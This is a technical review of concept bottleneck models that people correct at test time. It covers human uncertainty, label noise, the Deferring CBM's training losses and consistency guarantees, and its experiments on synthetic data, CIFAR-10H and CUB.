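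The first tests used simulated doubt. Each example in the UMNIST dataset consists of ten images of handwritten zeros and ones, and the task is to count the ones. A setting δ controls the amount of doubt. With δ = 0.4, each image of a one gets a random concept value between 0.6 and 1, and each image of a zero gets a value between 0 and 0.4. The program blends the images to match, so a one with the value 0.7 is 30% zero. Models trained on labels of only 0 or 1 benefited much less from these uncertain corrections, even when the doubt was slight. The blended images are harder to read, which may explain part of the loss. But corrections also became less useful when Collins and colleagues softened the concept labels of the CheXpert X-rays.

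To study real doubt, they used the original CUB labels, where crowdworkers had marked their answers "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". They had to convert these marks into numbers for the model, but nobody knows what number a worker meant by "probably", and different choices sometimes changed the accuracy after corrections dramatically. Each mark also covers a group of concepts. A worker who is "probably" right about a beak may be certain that it isn't rounded and hesitate only between dagger-shaped and pointed. Spreading the doubt over every beak shape could make corrections much less useful.

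Collins and colleagues then asked 89 people on the crowdsourcing site Prolific for actual probabilities. Each person saw two birds and went through all 28 concept groups, selecting the plausible options and dragging a bar to show how likely each one was. The dataset, CUB-S, contains 4,984 answers. The models had got about half of the images wrong.

A person is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely are true 70% of the time. Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, though many easy zeros for rare colours such as purple improved their scores. A few participants were far off. On average, people gave unlikely options too little probability and likely options too much, perhaps because rounding to 0 or 100 takes less effort. They rarely chose the obscure colour "buff", even when it was appropriate. Because the scoring used species-level labels, it could count accurate reports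 as mistakes.

These answers were hard for the models to use. Even when Skyline chose the concepts, some answers turned a correct species prediction into a wrong one. Training on uncertain labels recovered part of the lost accuracy if the labels were not too uncertain.

Recording uncertainty can still be better than hiding it. When Collins and colleagues recorded CheXpert's "uncertain" label as 0, the models could not distinguish it from "absent", and corrections worked better with a value above 0. Shin and colleagues had the same problem with the black tern's hidden wings.

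### An expert who is right 80% of the time

With real photographs, it is hard to tell whether a correction failed because the person was wrong, the concept list was too short, or the model misused the answer. *Measuring What Matters* separates these causes by using pictures of fictional robots whose types follow a rule the researchers wrote.

The robots are either Glorps or Drents. Each of the 7,680 designs combines nine body parts, such as a round or square head, pointed or flat feet, and knees or no knees. The models' input images have a resolution of only 32 pixels, at which knees are too small to make out, so the concept predictor is right about knees only half the time, no better than chance.

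Three correctors answer questions about the robots:

- The perfect corrector is an oracle.
- The expert is a simulation that is right 80% of the time on every concept.
- The language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, answers from a sharper 224-pixel image.

The program requests corrections only for robots whose predicted type has more than a 20% chance of changing as a result. For those robots, it chooses the concepts most likely to change the predicted type, up to a set limit. With no limit, it replaces all their concepts.

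The table shows the percent accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model. The model's seven concepts include everything the rule depends on. The researchers call this the "oracle" concept set, though "oracle" here doesn't mean someone who answers questions. In the version with rare Drents, 87.5% of the robots are Glorps.

| Concepts corrected per robot | Rare Drents: perfect | Rare Drents: expert | Rare Drents: language model | Balanced: perfect | Balanced: expert | Balanced: language model |
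|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| Up to 1 | 95.2 | 89.8 | 84.7 | 91.8 | 88.6 | 83.9 |
| Up to 3 | 96.6 | 89.0 | 85.1 | 91.8 | 86.6 | 83.5 |
| All | 97.3 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |

When Drents were rare, correcting every concept raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points with perfect answers and by 6.7 points with the expert's answers, so testing only with perfect answers would have doubled the apparent benefit. The language model's corrections raised accuracy only to 87.5%, the same accuracy as answering "Glorp" every time.

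In the balanced version, one answer from the expert raised accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6%, slightly above the 88% of a standard network without concepts. Allowing more answers then lowered it, to 86.6% with three and 86.0% with all seven. With perfect answers, the extra corrections made almost no difference, so testing with an oracle could not have revealed this problem.

A corrector's average accuracy is a poor guide to how useful its corrections will be. The expert and the language model were each right about 80% of the time on average, but the expert was far more useful because the language model was right only 50% of the time about knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped only the two correctors' answers about knees, accuracy on the balanced task with up to one correction rose from 83.9% to 88.5% for the language model and fell from 88.6% to 84.0%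 for the expert. Swapping the answers on any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

To test whether the model should ignore a concept that it can't detect, the researchers forced the weight on knees to zero. Accuracy before corrections improved, but the gain from correcting every concept fell from about 8 points to between 1 and 2, because the model could no longer use the correction it most needed.

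### Where perfect answers fail

Some of the other models in the study lost accuracy even when every correction was right. One was the energy-based concept bottleneck model (ECBM), which predicts the robot's type directly from the image until somebody makes a correction, and from the concept values after that. With the same seven concepts on the balanced task, its accuracy started at 87.3%. One perfect correction lowered this to 85.0%, because the model stopped using the image while most of its concept values were still uncorrected predictions. Correcting every concept raised accuracy to 91.0%.

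When the probabilistic concept bottleneck model (ProbCBM) cannot detect a concept, here knees, its constants for "present" and "absent" are nearly identical. Correcting knees therefore removes information from the image and adds almost nothing. In the version with rare Drents, ProbCBM answered "Glorp" for every robot, and a single perfect correction left its accuracy at 87.5%.

Missing concepts also limit accuracy, even when every answer is correct. In another test, the concept list named the six kinds of foot that annotators would have seen in the training sample, instead of "pointed" or "flat". About 40% of the test robots had other kinds of feet, so all six foot concepts were false for them. With every concept corrected, the standard model was right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the rest.

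Accuracy fell most with automatically generated concepts. These tests used a label-free concept bottleneck model, which gets its concept labels from CLIP, a network that scores how well a phrase matches an image. When a language model wrote the concepts, correcting all of them to their true values lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 64.1%.

The researchers found the cause by "correcting" each model with its own predictions, rounded to present or absent, which removes only the finer detail in the scores. On the robots that received corrections, accuracy fell by 7.8 points, the same drop as with the true values. The model had been relying on leakage, and any intervention erased it.

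The results were similar on real images. On photographs of 25 CUB species, correcting every concept lowered a label-free model's accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%. On Derm7pt, a set of skin lesion images, two corrections lowered a label-free model's accuracy from 69.7% to 60.0%, while a model trained on clinicians' concept labels improved from 69.0% to 73.6%.

A second benchmark in the study shows that right answers can also take more work than they save. The model checks whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. It decides only the boards on which it can meet a target of 99% accuracy, and a person verifies individual concepts on the others. The work saved is the share of boards the model ends up deciding, minus the average share of concepts the person has to verify.

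On clearly legible boards, the standard model decided 79.8% without help. Allowing up to three checks per deferred board raised the work saved to 81.9%, but allowing all 27 reduced it to 74.5%. These figures varied widely between training runs. About 42% of the deferred boards remained undecided even when every concept was correct. The task predictor was at fault, as it gave boards with two broken constraints an 89% chance of being valid.

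### Mistakes in the training labels

So far, the mistakes have come from the person correcting a finished model. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, put them in the training data instead. They flipped each concept label with a fixed probability, called the noise level, and changed each species label to a random other one with the same probability. Flipping only the concept labels did nearly as much damage as changing both kinds of label. The table gives percentages for an independently trained model on CUB, with perfect corrections.

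| Noise level | Concepts right | Species right, no corrections | Species right, 5 most uncertain concepts corrected | Species right, all concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5 | 74.3 | 81.8 | 99.8 |
| 20% | 91.6 | 50.3 | 71.2 | 95.7 |
| 40% | 85.4 | 4.0 | 6.9 | 53.1 |

At 40% noise, the model still predicted 85.4% of concepts correctly but almost never identified the species. About 23% of the concepts accounted for most of the mistakes. The model's accuracy on those concepts was only 39.6%, compared with 98.6% on the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction were all in this group.

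Park and colleagues suggest that noise harms rare concepts most, because it makes all concepts appear about equally common. Suppose 10 birds in 100 have orange legs. With 40% noise, 6 of those 10 keep the label "orange legs" and 36 of the other 90 wrongly gain it, so only 6 of the 42 labels are true.

With every concept corrected, the model trained with 40% noise reached only 53.1% accuracy, well short of the 74.3% that the clean model achieved without help. Its task predictor had also been trained on the noisy concept labels, so it had learned the wrong connections between concepts and species. For Le Conte's sparrow, a grey back was one of the strongest clues in the clean model but had almost no influence at 40% noise, so correcting that concept would have little effect on the prediction.

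Park and colleagues tested wrong corrections by deliberately setting random concepts to the wrong value. After a few such mistakes, the model trained on clean labels lost little accuracy, but models trained on noisy labels lost much more.

Joint training protected the final answer better but the concepts less well. On a set of animal photographs, a jointly trained model's accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 81.7% at 40% noise. On CUB with the same noise, only 57.3% of the jointly trained model's concept predictions were right, which is close to chance, so a person would learn little from them.

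Park and colleagues' remedy is sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favors network weights where small changes barely raise the loss. At 20% noise, it raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2%. Correcting the five most uncertain concepts then raised accuracy to 75.2%, slightly above that of the model trained without noise and given no corrections. At 40% noise, the same combination reached only 8.0%.

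Random flips at 40% are an extreme case, but ordinary labels can also be poor. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT to fill in the CUB concepts for each species, and its answers matched the human labels only 21.8% of the time. A model trained on ChatGPT's answers still identified 68.5% of the birds. Accuracy fell little given such poor agreement, perhaps because ChatGPT labelled each species once, so its mistakes, unlike random flips, were the same on every photograph of a species and could still help to tell species apart.

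### When a correction raises the error rate

Suppose that the model is right about a concept with probability a, and the expert is right with probability e. Replacing the model's prediction with the expert's answer changes the error rate by

(1 − e) − (1 − a) = a − e.

If there is no penalty for asking the expert, replacing the model's prediction with the expert's answer raises the concept's error rate whenever the expert is less accurate than the model, and leaves it unchanged when their accuracies are equal (e = a). This holds even if the expert and the model tend to make the same mistakes. It also explains the results for the swapped answers about knees. The concept predictor was right 50% of the time, so an expert with 80% accuracy reduced the number of mistakes by 30 per 100 robots, while a language model with 50% accuracy did not reduce it.

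An expert can be worth asking about some concepts and not others. At 20% noise, Park and colleagues' model was right about 66% of the time on the vulnerable concepts (roughly 26 of the 112) and 99% of the time on the other 86. Suppose an expert who is right 80% of the time on every concept corrects this model. The table shows the expected number of wrong concept values per photograph.

| Values supplied by the expert | Wrong among the 26 | Wrong among the 86 | Total wrong |
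|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 0.9 | 9.7 |
| All 112 | 5.2 | 17.2 | 22.4 |
| Only the 26 | 5.2 | 0.9 | **6.1** |

Correcting every concept more than doubles the mistakes, while correcting only the vulnerable ones cuts them by over a third. The same effect probably explains why more answers from the robot expert lowered accuracy. After knees, the remaining questions were about body parts visible to the model, and its predictions for them may well have been right more than 80% of the time.

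An expert's answer matters only when it differs from the model's prediction, and for a yes-or-no concept exactly one of the two is then right. If the model and the expert make mistakes independently on one of the 86 concepts, the expert is right and the model wrong in 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.8% of cases, while the expert is wrong and the model right in 0.2 × 0.99 = 19.8%. The expert is therefore wrong 96% of the time when overruling the model.

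Whether a correction is likely to help depends on how accurate the model and the person are on that kind of case, which can differ greatly from their average accuracy. The model gives the shaded song sparrow a value of 0.2 for "striped chest". If its confidence is well calibrated, its prediction of a plain chest is right for 80% of such photographs. A birder might be right about 90% of chests overall but only 70% of those in deep shade. Replacing the model's predictions with the birder's answers on the shaded photographs would then increase the mistakes from 20 to 30 per 100. Collins and colleagues similarly point out that a concept that is hard for the model is a poor one to ask about if it is also hard for the person.

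A lower concept error rate doesn't guarantee a better final answer, and the Deferring CBM compares itself with the expert separately on the task label. If there is a penalty for deferring, the expert must be better than the model by more than that penalty for the model to defer.

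## The Deferring Concept Bottleneck Model: how it is trained

Pugnana and colleagues built the Deferring CBM from many small deferring systems, one for each concept and one for the task label. Each system compares the model with the expert on its own concept or label, because an expert may be better than the model at one and worse at another. For example, a birder may see the shaded sparrow's chest better than the model does and still be worse at naming the species.

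### From photograph to answer

An ordinary concept predictor chooses between two values for "striped chest", present and absent. In the Deferring CBM, the predictor has a third output, "defer". For CUB, the model has 112 concept predictors with three outputs each, and a task predictor with 201 outputs, one for each of the 200 species and one for "defer".

Each concept predictor takes the photograph as input and returns its highest-scoring output. For the sparrow, the beak and wing predictors might return "present" and the chest predictor "defer". The birder then labels only the chest. This label completes the list of concepts, and the other two values stand even if the birder would have disagreed with them. The task predictor receives the completed list without any indication of which values came from a person. It returns either a species or "defer". If it defers, the birder names the species,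 and that answer is final.

The Deferring CBM makes all its concept decisions at once, before the birder has answered anything, whereas CooP rescores the remaining concepts after every answer. The birder may therefore have to answer questions about both the chest and streaks on the flanks, even if the first answer would have settled the second. The Deferring CBM can also defer five concepts to the birder and then defer the species as well, in which case the five answers do not affect the final result.

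For each photograph, training needs the expert's own answer about every concept and the species, along with the true values.

### The price of a question

Let v be the correct value of a concept or of the task label, m the output of its predictor and h the expert's answer. The loss for that one variable is

I(m ≠ defer) · I(m ≠ v) + I(m = defer) · (λ + I(h ≠ v)).

A prediction has a loss of 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. A deferral has a loss of λ, plus 1 if the expert is wrong. Pugnana and colleagues sum these losses over all the concepts and the task label, using the same λ, between 0 and 1, for each.

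Suppose λ is 0.10. The model defers to the birder on the chest, and the birder gets it right (0.10). The model predicts the beak correctly (0), the wings incorrectly (1) and the species correctly (0). The total is 1.10. If the birder had been wrong about the chest, the total would have been 2.10.

The rule for deferring follows from comparing expected costs. As before, a is the chance that the model's best guess is right and e is the chance that the expert is right, both for cases that look like this one to the predictor. Keeping the decision costs 1 − a on average, and deferring costs λ + (1 − e). Deferring is cheaper when

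e − λ > a.

If an expert is right 90% of the time and the model's best guess has a probability of 0.60, the expected loss is 0.40 for predicting and 0.10 + λ for deferring. At λ = 0.10, deferring has an expected loss of 0.20, so the model should defer. At λ = 0.35, that loss rises to 0.45, so the model should predict even though the expert is more accurate. The two options have equal expected loss at λ = 0.30.

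For a yes-or-no concept, the model's best guess always has a probability of at least 0.5. Even a perfect expert can therefore reduce the chance of error by at most 0.5, so deferring a concept has no net benefit once λ reaches 0.5. For an expert who is right 80% of the time, the limit is 0.3.

The task label has a higher limit. With 200 species, the best guess can have a probability as low as 1/200, so deferring to a perfect expert can be worthwhile until λ reaches 0.995. At λ = 0.6, the model may still defer to the birder on the species but will never defer on whether the chest is striped. This is odd for a concept bottleneck model, which appeals partly because people can judge concepts more easily than the answer. Pugnana and colleagues concede that a single λ for both might be impractical for this reason, and leave separate values to future work.

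### A loss that training can minimise

The sum of zero-one losses is as hard to train on as the single one. Pugnana and colleagues first replace each term with the surrogate that treats "defer" as one more possible answer:

−log p(v) − I(h = v) · log p(defer).

For CUB, the full loss is the sum of 113 of these terms. It contains no λ, so it doesn't penalize deferring to the expert. When the expert is much better than the model, Pugnana and colleagues expect a model trained this way to underfit and defer almost always.

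Their penalised loss includes the cost. For each variable it is

−log p(v) − (1 − λ) · I(h = v) · log p(defer) − λ · I(h ≠ v) · Σ log p(k),

where the sum Σ runs over all the values k that the variable can take, leaving out "defer". The first term rewards a large share on the correct value, as before. The second rewards deferring when the expert was right, but less so as λ grows. The third applies only when the expert was wrong. It rewards a larger share on every possible value, right or wrong, which draws probability away from "defer".

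It is not obvious that this produces the rule e − λ > a, but with cross-entropy the check is short. Over many similar cases, the loss is smallest when each output's share is proportional to its average weight in the loss. The model's best guess is the correct value in a fraction a of the cases, and it also collects λ from each of the fraction 1 − e in which the expert was wrong. "Defer" collects 1 − λ from each case the expert got right. The model therefore defers when

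(1 − λ)e > a + λ(1 − e).

Multiplied out, both sides contain −λe, which cancels and leaves e − λ > a.

The preprint's appendix derives the penalised loss in stages. An intermediate version has the (1 − λ) discount but not the third term, and it follows a different rule, deferring when (1 − λ)e > a. The table compares the two rules for the expert at 0.90 and the model at 0.60.

| | λ = 0.10 | λ = 0.32 | λ = 0.35 |
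|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of predicting | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average cost of deferring | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Full loss: weight on best guess / on "defer" | 0.610 / 0.810 | 0.632 / 0.612 | 0.635 / 0.585 |
| Discount alone: weight on best guess / on "defer" | 0.600 / 0.810 | 0.600 / 0.612 | 0.600 / 0.585 |
| Cheaper choice | defer | predict | predict |

At λ = 0.32, the discount alone makes the model defer even when predicting would have a lower expected loss. This happens because it applies the penalty λ for deferring only when the expert answers correctly, so the average penalty is λe instead of λ. The third term adds the missing λ(1 − e).

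The gap is small here because the expert is good. For a bird that is hard to identify, suppose the model's best guess has a probability of 0.20 and the expert is right 40% of the time. At λ = 0.30, the discounted weight on "defer" is 0.28, more than 0.20, so the discount alone leads the model to defer. But the average penalty is 0.90 for deferring and 0.80 for predicting. Weak experts get the largest undeserved discount, which is a drawback in a method meant for fallible experts. With an oracle, e is 1, so the third term is zero and the two losses are identical.

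### Keeping the expert's score below 100%

Cross-entropy gets the decision right in theory but gives poor estimates of e, the probability that the expert is right. Without a cost, the share on "defer" should settle at e / (1 + e), because the weights on the possible values add up to 1 and the weight on "defer" is e. So e can be estimated as p(defer) / (1 − p(defer)). A share of 0.33 gives an estimate of about 0.5. But a network can also output a share of 0.6, which gives an estimate of 1.5, and a probability can't be greater than 1.

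Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, traced this fault to the symmetry of the earlier losses rather than to the softmax, the usual conversion of scores into shares. The earlier losses treat "defer" exactly like the other answers. It is a different kind of output, because exactly one of the possible values is correct and the expert can be right whichever one it is.

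The asymmetric softmax uses the same scores to compute the probability of each value and to estimate the expert's chance of being right. Suppose a variable has three possible values whose scores, after the usual exponential, are 6, 3 and 1, and "defer" has a score of 8. The probabilities of the values are calculated without "defer" and come to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The expert's estimated chance of being right is the "defer" score divided by the sum of all the scores except the largest of the three: 8 / (8 + 3 + 1) = 0.67. This estimate can never exceed 1 because the sum includes the "defer" score.

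The expert's denominator leaves out the best guess's score of 6, so the expert gets 8 / (8 + 4) and the best guess gets 6 / (6 + 4). Because both denominators add the same 4, the expert's figure is higher exactly when the score for "defer" is higher. This means the model can still choose its highest-scoring output.

Without a penalty for deferring, the training loss becomes ordinary classification plus a separate yes-or-no prediction of whether the expert will be right. The penalty can be added to this loss too, and minimizing it gives the same rule for deferring, e − λ > a. But the penalty shifts the model's estimates. For the expert with accuracy 0.90 and a yes-or-no concept at λ = 0.10, the model's estimate for the expert settles at 0.79, so it no longer measures accuracy directly.

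Pugnana and colleagues used the asymmetric softmax for their main experiments. An appendix comparison on synthetic data suggests why this choice matters. With a perfect expert and λ = 0.5, deferring a concept cannot bring a net benefit. The asymmetric version deferred no concepts in this setting, but the cross-entropy version deferred about 17% of concept values.

### When the penalty blurs the labels

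For a single variable, the penalised loss is the one Liu, Cao and colleagues had published in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses* (2024). They also point out that, as a side effect, the third term spreads weight evenly over all the possible values. This is known as label smoothing, and too much of it makes a classifier hard to train.

The size of the effect depends on the number of possible values. If λ is 0.10 and the expert is right 80% of the time, every possible value gains a weight of 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. For a yes-or-no concept, this adds only 0.04 to the weight of 1 that comes from the true labels, which hardly matters. For 200 species it adds 4, so four fifths of the weight on species carries no information about which bird is in the picture. The best guess still scores highest at the minimum of the loss, but its lead shrinks, and a network trained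 on limited data may miss it.

Liu and colleagues' alternative gives the extra weight only to the value with the highest probability under the current model. That value still gains λ(1 − e), so the deferral rule is unchanged, and the other 199 species get no extra weight.

Pugnana and colleagues tried both versions on the synthetic data and saw no noteworthy difference. Some of those runs used perfect experts, for whom the third term is always zero and the two versions are the same loss. Only the runs with fallible experts could have shown a difference. The CUB experiments could not resolve the question either, because their simulated expert always knew the species.

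### A likelihood that is only a bound

Pugnana and colleagues also present the cost-free loss as the result of maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the recorded data most probable. They say this link between maximum likelihood and learning to defer is new, as far as they know, but it is looser than it appears.

The derivation treats the model's output as a random draw from its shares. The system then reaches the correct value either by drawing that value or by drawing "defer" when the expert is right. The probability of the correct value is therefore

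p(v) + I(h = v) · p(defer),

and maximum likelihood minimises minus the logarithm of this sum. The training loss instead contains two separate logarithms. They give the same result when the expert is wrong, since the second part is then zero. When the expert is right, the separate logarithms add up to less than the logarithm of the sum. With shares of 0.3 and 0.5, the likelihood uses log 0.8 and the training loss uses log 0.15.

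The appendix justifies the replacement by proving this inequality, which makes the training objective a lower bound on the log-likelihood. But the parameters that maximise the lower bound may not maximise the log-likelihood, and here the two sets of parameters can lead to different decisions.

Suppose a concept is present in half of a group of photographs that look alike to the model, and the expert labels it correctly 60% of the time, whether it is present or absent. The model can be right only half the time, so it should defer if there is no penalty for asking the expert. But the exact likelihood is highest with shares of 0.4 for "present", 0.4 for "absent" and 0.2 for "defer", so a model trained on it would guess. It would defer only if the expert were right more than two thirds of the time. Maximizing the bound instead gives shares of 0.31, 0.31 and 0.38, so the model correctly defers.

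So the approximation improves the loss. The consistency proof, which Mozannar and Sontag had already given for a single label, justifies using it, and the likelihood adds little support.

The derivation of the λ terms is similarly loose. It starts from two constraints. The first requires the average log-probability of deferring when the expert is right to be below zero, which is true of any softmax with finite scores because its probabilities are always below 1. The second requires the model to put little probability on "defer" when the expert is wrong. For this constraint, the derivation replaces the logarithm of the values' combined probability with the sum of their separate log-probabilities, which produces the third term and its label smoothing.

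### What the guarantee requires

The central theorem states that both losses are consistent with the summed zero-one loss, the first without a cost and the second with one. The proof adds a single step to the earlier results for one variable: if each surrogate has its own parameters, minimising the sum minimises each surrogate separately, which in turn minimises that variable's zero-one loss.

The step fails once two predictors share parameters. In the invented example below, a shared part of the network has only two possible settings.

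| | Surrogate loss, setting A | Surrogate loss, setting B | Errors per 100, setting A | Errors per 100, setting B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | **0.2** | 0.5 | **10** | 20 |
| Cone-shaped beak | 0.9 | **0.4** | 25 | **20** |
| Total | 1.1 | **0.9** | **35** | 40 |

For each concept alone, the setting with the lower surrogate loss also has fewer errors. But B has the lower total surrogate loss even though A has fewer errors in total.

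This creates a practical problem for image models, which normally use one large network, the encoder, to turn pixels into features for all the concept predictors. To solve this, Pugnana and colleagues first train an encoder to predict either the concepts or the task label, then freeze it and discard its output layers. They then train a small separate network for each concept on the encoder's features, and another for the task label on the concept values. For CUB, the encoder was a ResNet-34, a standard image network, trained to identify the species.

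Freezing the encoder restores the conditions of the theorem, but the guarantee then covers only the information that the features preserve. An encoder trained to recognize sparrows in any light may discard information about shade. If the birder is less reliable in deep shade, the chest predictor needs that information to decide whether to defer. Without it, the predictor can only use the birder's average reliability over all photographs with the same features.

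The frozen encoder also limits how far the model can specialise in cases the expert handles badly. The encoder finishes training before the expert's answers are used, so only the small networks on top of it can adapt to those answers.

Pugnana (2025), in the short announcement *Paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025*, says the guarantee holds under the assumption that the concepts are independent. The likelihood derivation needs this assumption because it multiplies the concepts' probabilities together. The error count, however, is a sum, so deciding separately for each concept is still the best way to minimise it when concepts are related, provided that each predictor receives only the image. The assumption leaves some information unused, since a birder's answer about the chest often helps to predict the flanks, but no other concept predictor receives it. Pugnana and colleagues list relationships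 among concepts as an open direction.

### Perfect concepts in training, imperfect ones in use

The other condition is that the concept predictors must be trained independently, so that the species loss does not influence them. Pugnana and colleagues accept slightly lower accuracy in return.

The arrangement works as intended when the concept set is incomplete. Suppose song sparrows and Lincoln's sparrows share the same concept values and are equally common. In the task predictor's training data, those values are then paired with each species half the time. If a birder can tell the two apart 90% of the time, the task predictor should defer at any λ below 0.4. This doesn't depend on the concept predictors' mistakes, because the ambiguity is there even when every concept is correct.

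The task predictor may fail to defer when a concept value is wrong. Suppose the chest predictor wrongly reports a plain chest and does not defer, so the list of concept values now matches a chipping sparrow. In training, that list always belonged to a chipping sparrow, so the task predictor is likely to predict that species confidently rather than defer. The theorem does not cover this case, since it describes how well the task predictor does on true concept values. In use, the input mixes the model's guesses with the expert's answers, and either may be wrong.

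The problem is most severe on CUB, where the majority vote gives every photograph of a species the same concept list, and that list almost always identifies the species. The task predictor's training data therefore contains hardly any ambiguous cases, so under the rule it should almost never defer at any appreciable λ. Any deferrals in use must come from imperfect fitting or from lists unlike those in training. The predictor was not trained to make such deferrals, but they may well be useful, because a strange list often means that some concept is wrong.

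The task predictor also receives only the list, not the photograph. It can learn that the birder is bad at identifying sparrows with a certain combination of markings, but it cannot distinguish a sharp photograph from a blurred one if both produce the same list.

*Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* describes a model that estimates a probability for each concept and carries that uncertainty through to the final prediction. In one example, the resulting probability of melanoma is 62%, below the required 90%, so the model makes no prediction until an expert confirms two of the concepts. In the Deferring CBM's formal definition, the task predictor instead receives a definite value for each concept, so it treats a chest the model considered 51% likely to be plain the same as one it considered 99% likely. Deferring the uncertain concept would solve this, but only if the expert is sufficiently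 more accurate than the model to justify deferring.

### Every concept error counts as one

The summed loss adds 1 for each wrong concept, regardless of which concept it is or whether the error changes the answer. In this invented example, λ is 0.15, a wrong chest value always changes the predicted species, and a wrong wing value never does.

| Concept | Model right | Expert right | Concept errors avoided per 100 questions | Decision | Species errors avoided per 100 questions |
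|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 80% | 90% | 10 | predict | 10 |
| Brown wings | 60% | 90% | 30 | defer | 0 |

The model defers to a human for 100 answers about wings that change nothing, but not for the answers that would have corrected its predictions for ten birds. The Deferring CBM has no equivalent of CooP's influence term.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether the concepts that are hard to predict are also the important ones, as they were when Park and colleagues added heavy noise to the CUB training labels. When they are, counting errors equally would still route many questions correctly. But they may not be in other settings, and people may have good reason to want correct concepts for their own sake, such as when a doctor reads them alongside the diagnosis.

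A lower λ for important concepts and a higher one for unimportant ones would help. The proof allows this, because it treats each variable's loss separately and does not require the losses to be alike. Choosing the values is harder, since the importance of the chest depends on the values of the bird's other concepts. Giving the chest a larger weight in the sum would not help, because the chest predictor has its own parameters. Multiplying its whole loss by ten multiplies the penalties for a question and for an error equally, so the comparison between them does not change.

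Even a separate λ for each concept would not account for the effort saved by asking about several concepts at once. The loss adds the full penalty for every question, so asking about both the beak and the chest adds twice the penalty of asking about one, even though the birder opens the photograph only once.

### Training everything together

Joint training would address both problems, since the species loss would then reach the concept predictors and the task predictor would learn from their actual output. The obstacle is that a choice between deferring and predicting is all or nothing, and training needs quantities that change smoothly. Pugnana and colleagues therefore let the task predictor see a blend during joint training:

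blended value = (1 − d) · model's value + d · expert's value,

where d is the model's probability of deferring that concept. If the model gives "striped chest" a value of 0.2, the expert says 1, and d is 0.7, the task predictor receives 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.76.

If a higher value for the chest would help the model name the species, training can now raise the value itself or raise d to give the expert's answer more weight. Training makes no such adjustment for concepts that don't affect the species prediction. Deferral can therefore depend on how much a concept matters to that prediction, which is impossible with separate training.

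The blend also creates new ways for information to leak, because the task predictor can pick up information about the image from the exact size of d as well as from the model's value. The 0.76 exists only during training, since in use the system takes either the model's value or the expert's. On the synthetic data, joint and independent training gave similar results. Joint training has no consistency proof, and Pugnana and colleagues describe finding a consistent loss for it as an open problem.

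## The Deferring Concept Bottleneck Model: what the experiments found

A Deferring CBM should defer a concept or the task label to the expert when the expert is more accurate than the model by more than λ. In a March 2025 preprint, Pugnana and colleagues tested how trained models behave on three datasets and reported accuracy and coverage for values of λ from 0 to 0.5. CUB has 112 concepts, so each percentage-point drop in concept coverage means 1.12 more questions for the expert per bird.

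### Three datasets and their experts

| Dataset | Cases | Concepts | Expert on concepts | Expert on the task label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1,000 | generated by a program | simulated, right 100%, 80% or 60% of the time | simulated, right 100%, 80% or 60% of the time |
| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 small photographs in ten classes | 16 | oracle | answers from real people |
| CUB | 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species | 112 | simulated, with errors | oracle |

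CIFAR-10H adds labels from real people to part of CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs with classes such as "cat" and "deer". Its 16 concepts are broader categories that a class does or does not belong to. People had not labelled these concepts, so Pugnana and colleagues used the true values as the expert's answers. For CUB, they followed Collins and colleagues and drew the expert's concept answers at random, with more errors where the original crowdworkers had been less sure.

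Two chart captions in the preprint swap the descriptions of the CIFAR-10H and CUB experts, but the results fit the table above. On CUB, for example, species accuracy approaches 100% when the model defers to the expert on nearly every bird, so the expert must always know the species.

Pugnana and colleagues compared the full model with an ordinary concept bottleneck model and with two networks that use no concepts. One of these networks always answers by itself, while the other, the deferring black box, can leave the task label to the expert. They also tested a label-only version of their own model, which can defer only on the task label, and a concepts-only version, which can defer only on concepts.

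The results are averages of five training runs on the synthetic data and three on the photographs. Every run used the same split into training and test cases, so the reported spread reflects random variation in training but not in the choice of test cases. The synthetic test set has only 200 cases, so at an accuracy of 83%, the choice of test cases alone gives a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. Comparisons between versions are more reliable than this suggests because all versions were tested on the same 200 cases.

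### Counting the questions

The table shows results on the synthetic data when the expert is an oracle on both the concepts and the label. All figures except λ are percentages. The two columns on the right show how often the expert answers in the full model.

| λ | Labels right, full model | Labels right, label-only | Labels right, concepts-only | Concept values from the expert | Labels from the expert |
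|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.9 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 99.8 | 98.2 | 90.7 | 92 | 70 |
| 0.10 | 98.0 | 88.0 | 91.9 | 76 | 35 |
| 0.15 | 95.0 | 88.4 | 90.7 | 64 | 17 |
| 0.20 | 88.6 | 84.4 | 88.5 | 52 | 5 |
| 0.30 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 83.5 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 83.0 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 0.10, the full model gets 98.0% of labels right, but the expert supplies 76% of the concept values and 35% of the labels. With ten concepts, the expert would give about eight answers per case. The 35% varies widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 13 points. At λ = 0.50, the model never defers and gets 83.0% right, like an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

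This expert also knows the label, so asking for it every time would take one question per case and give 100% accuracy. The full model at λ = 0.10 is right less often and uses more than one question per case, even if the list contains a single concept (0.76 + 0.35 = 1.11). The extra questions raise concept accuracy from about 84.5% without help to 99.5%, so they make sense only for somebody who wants correct concepts as well as the label.

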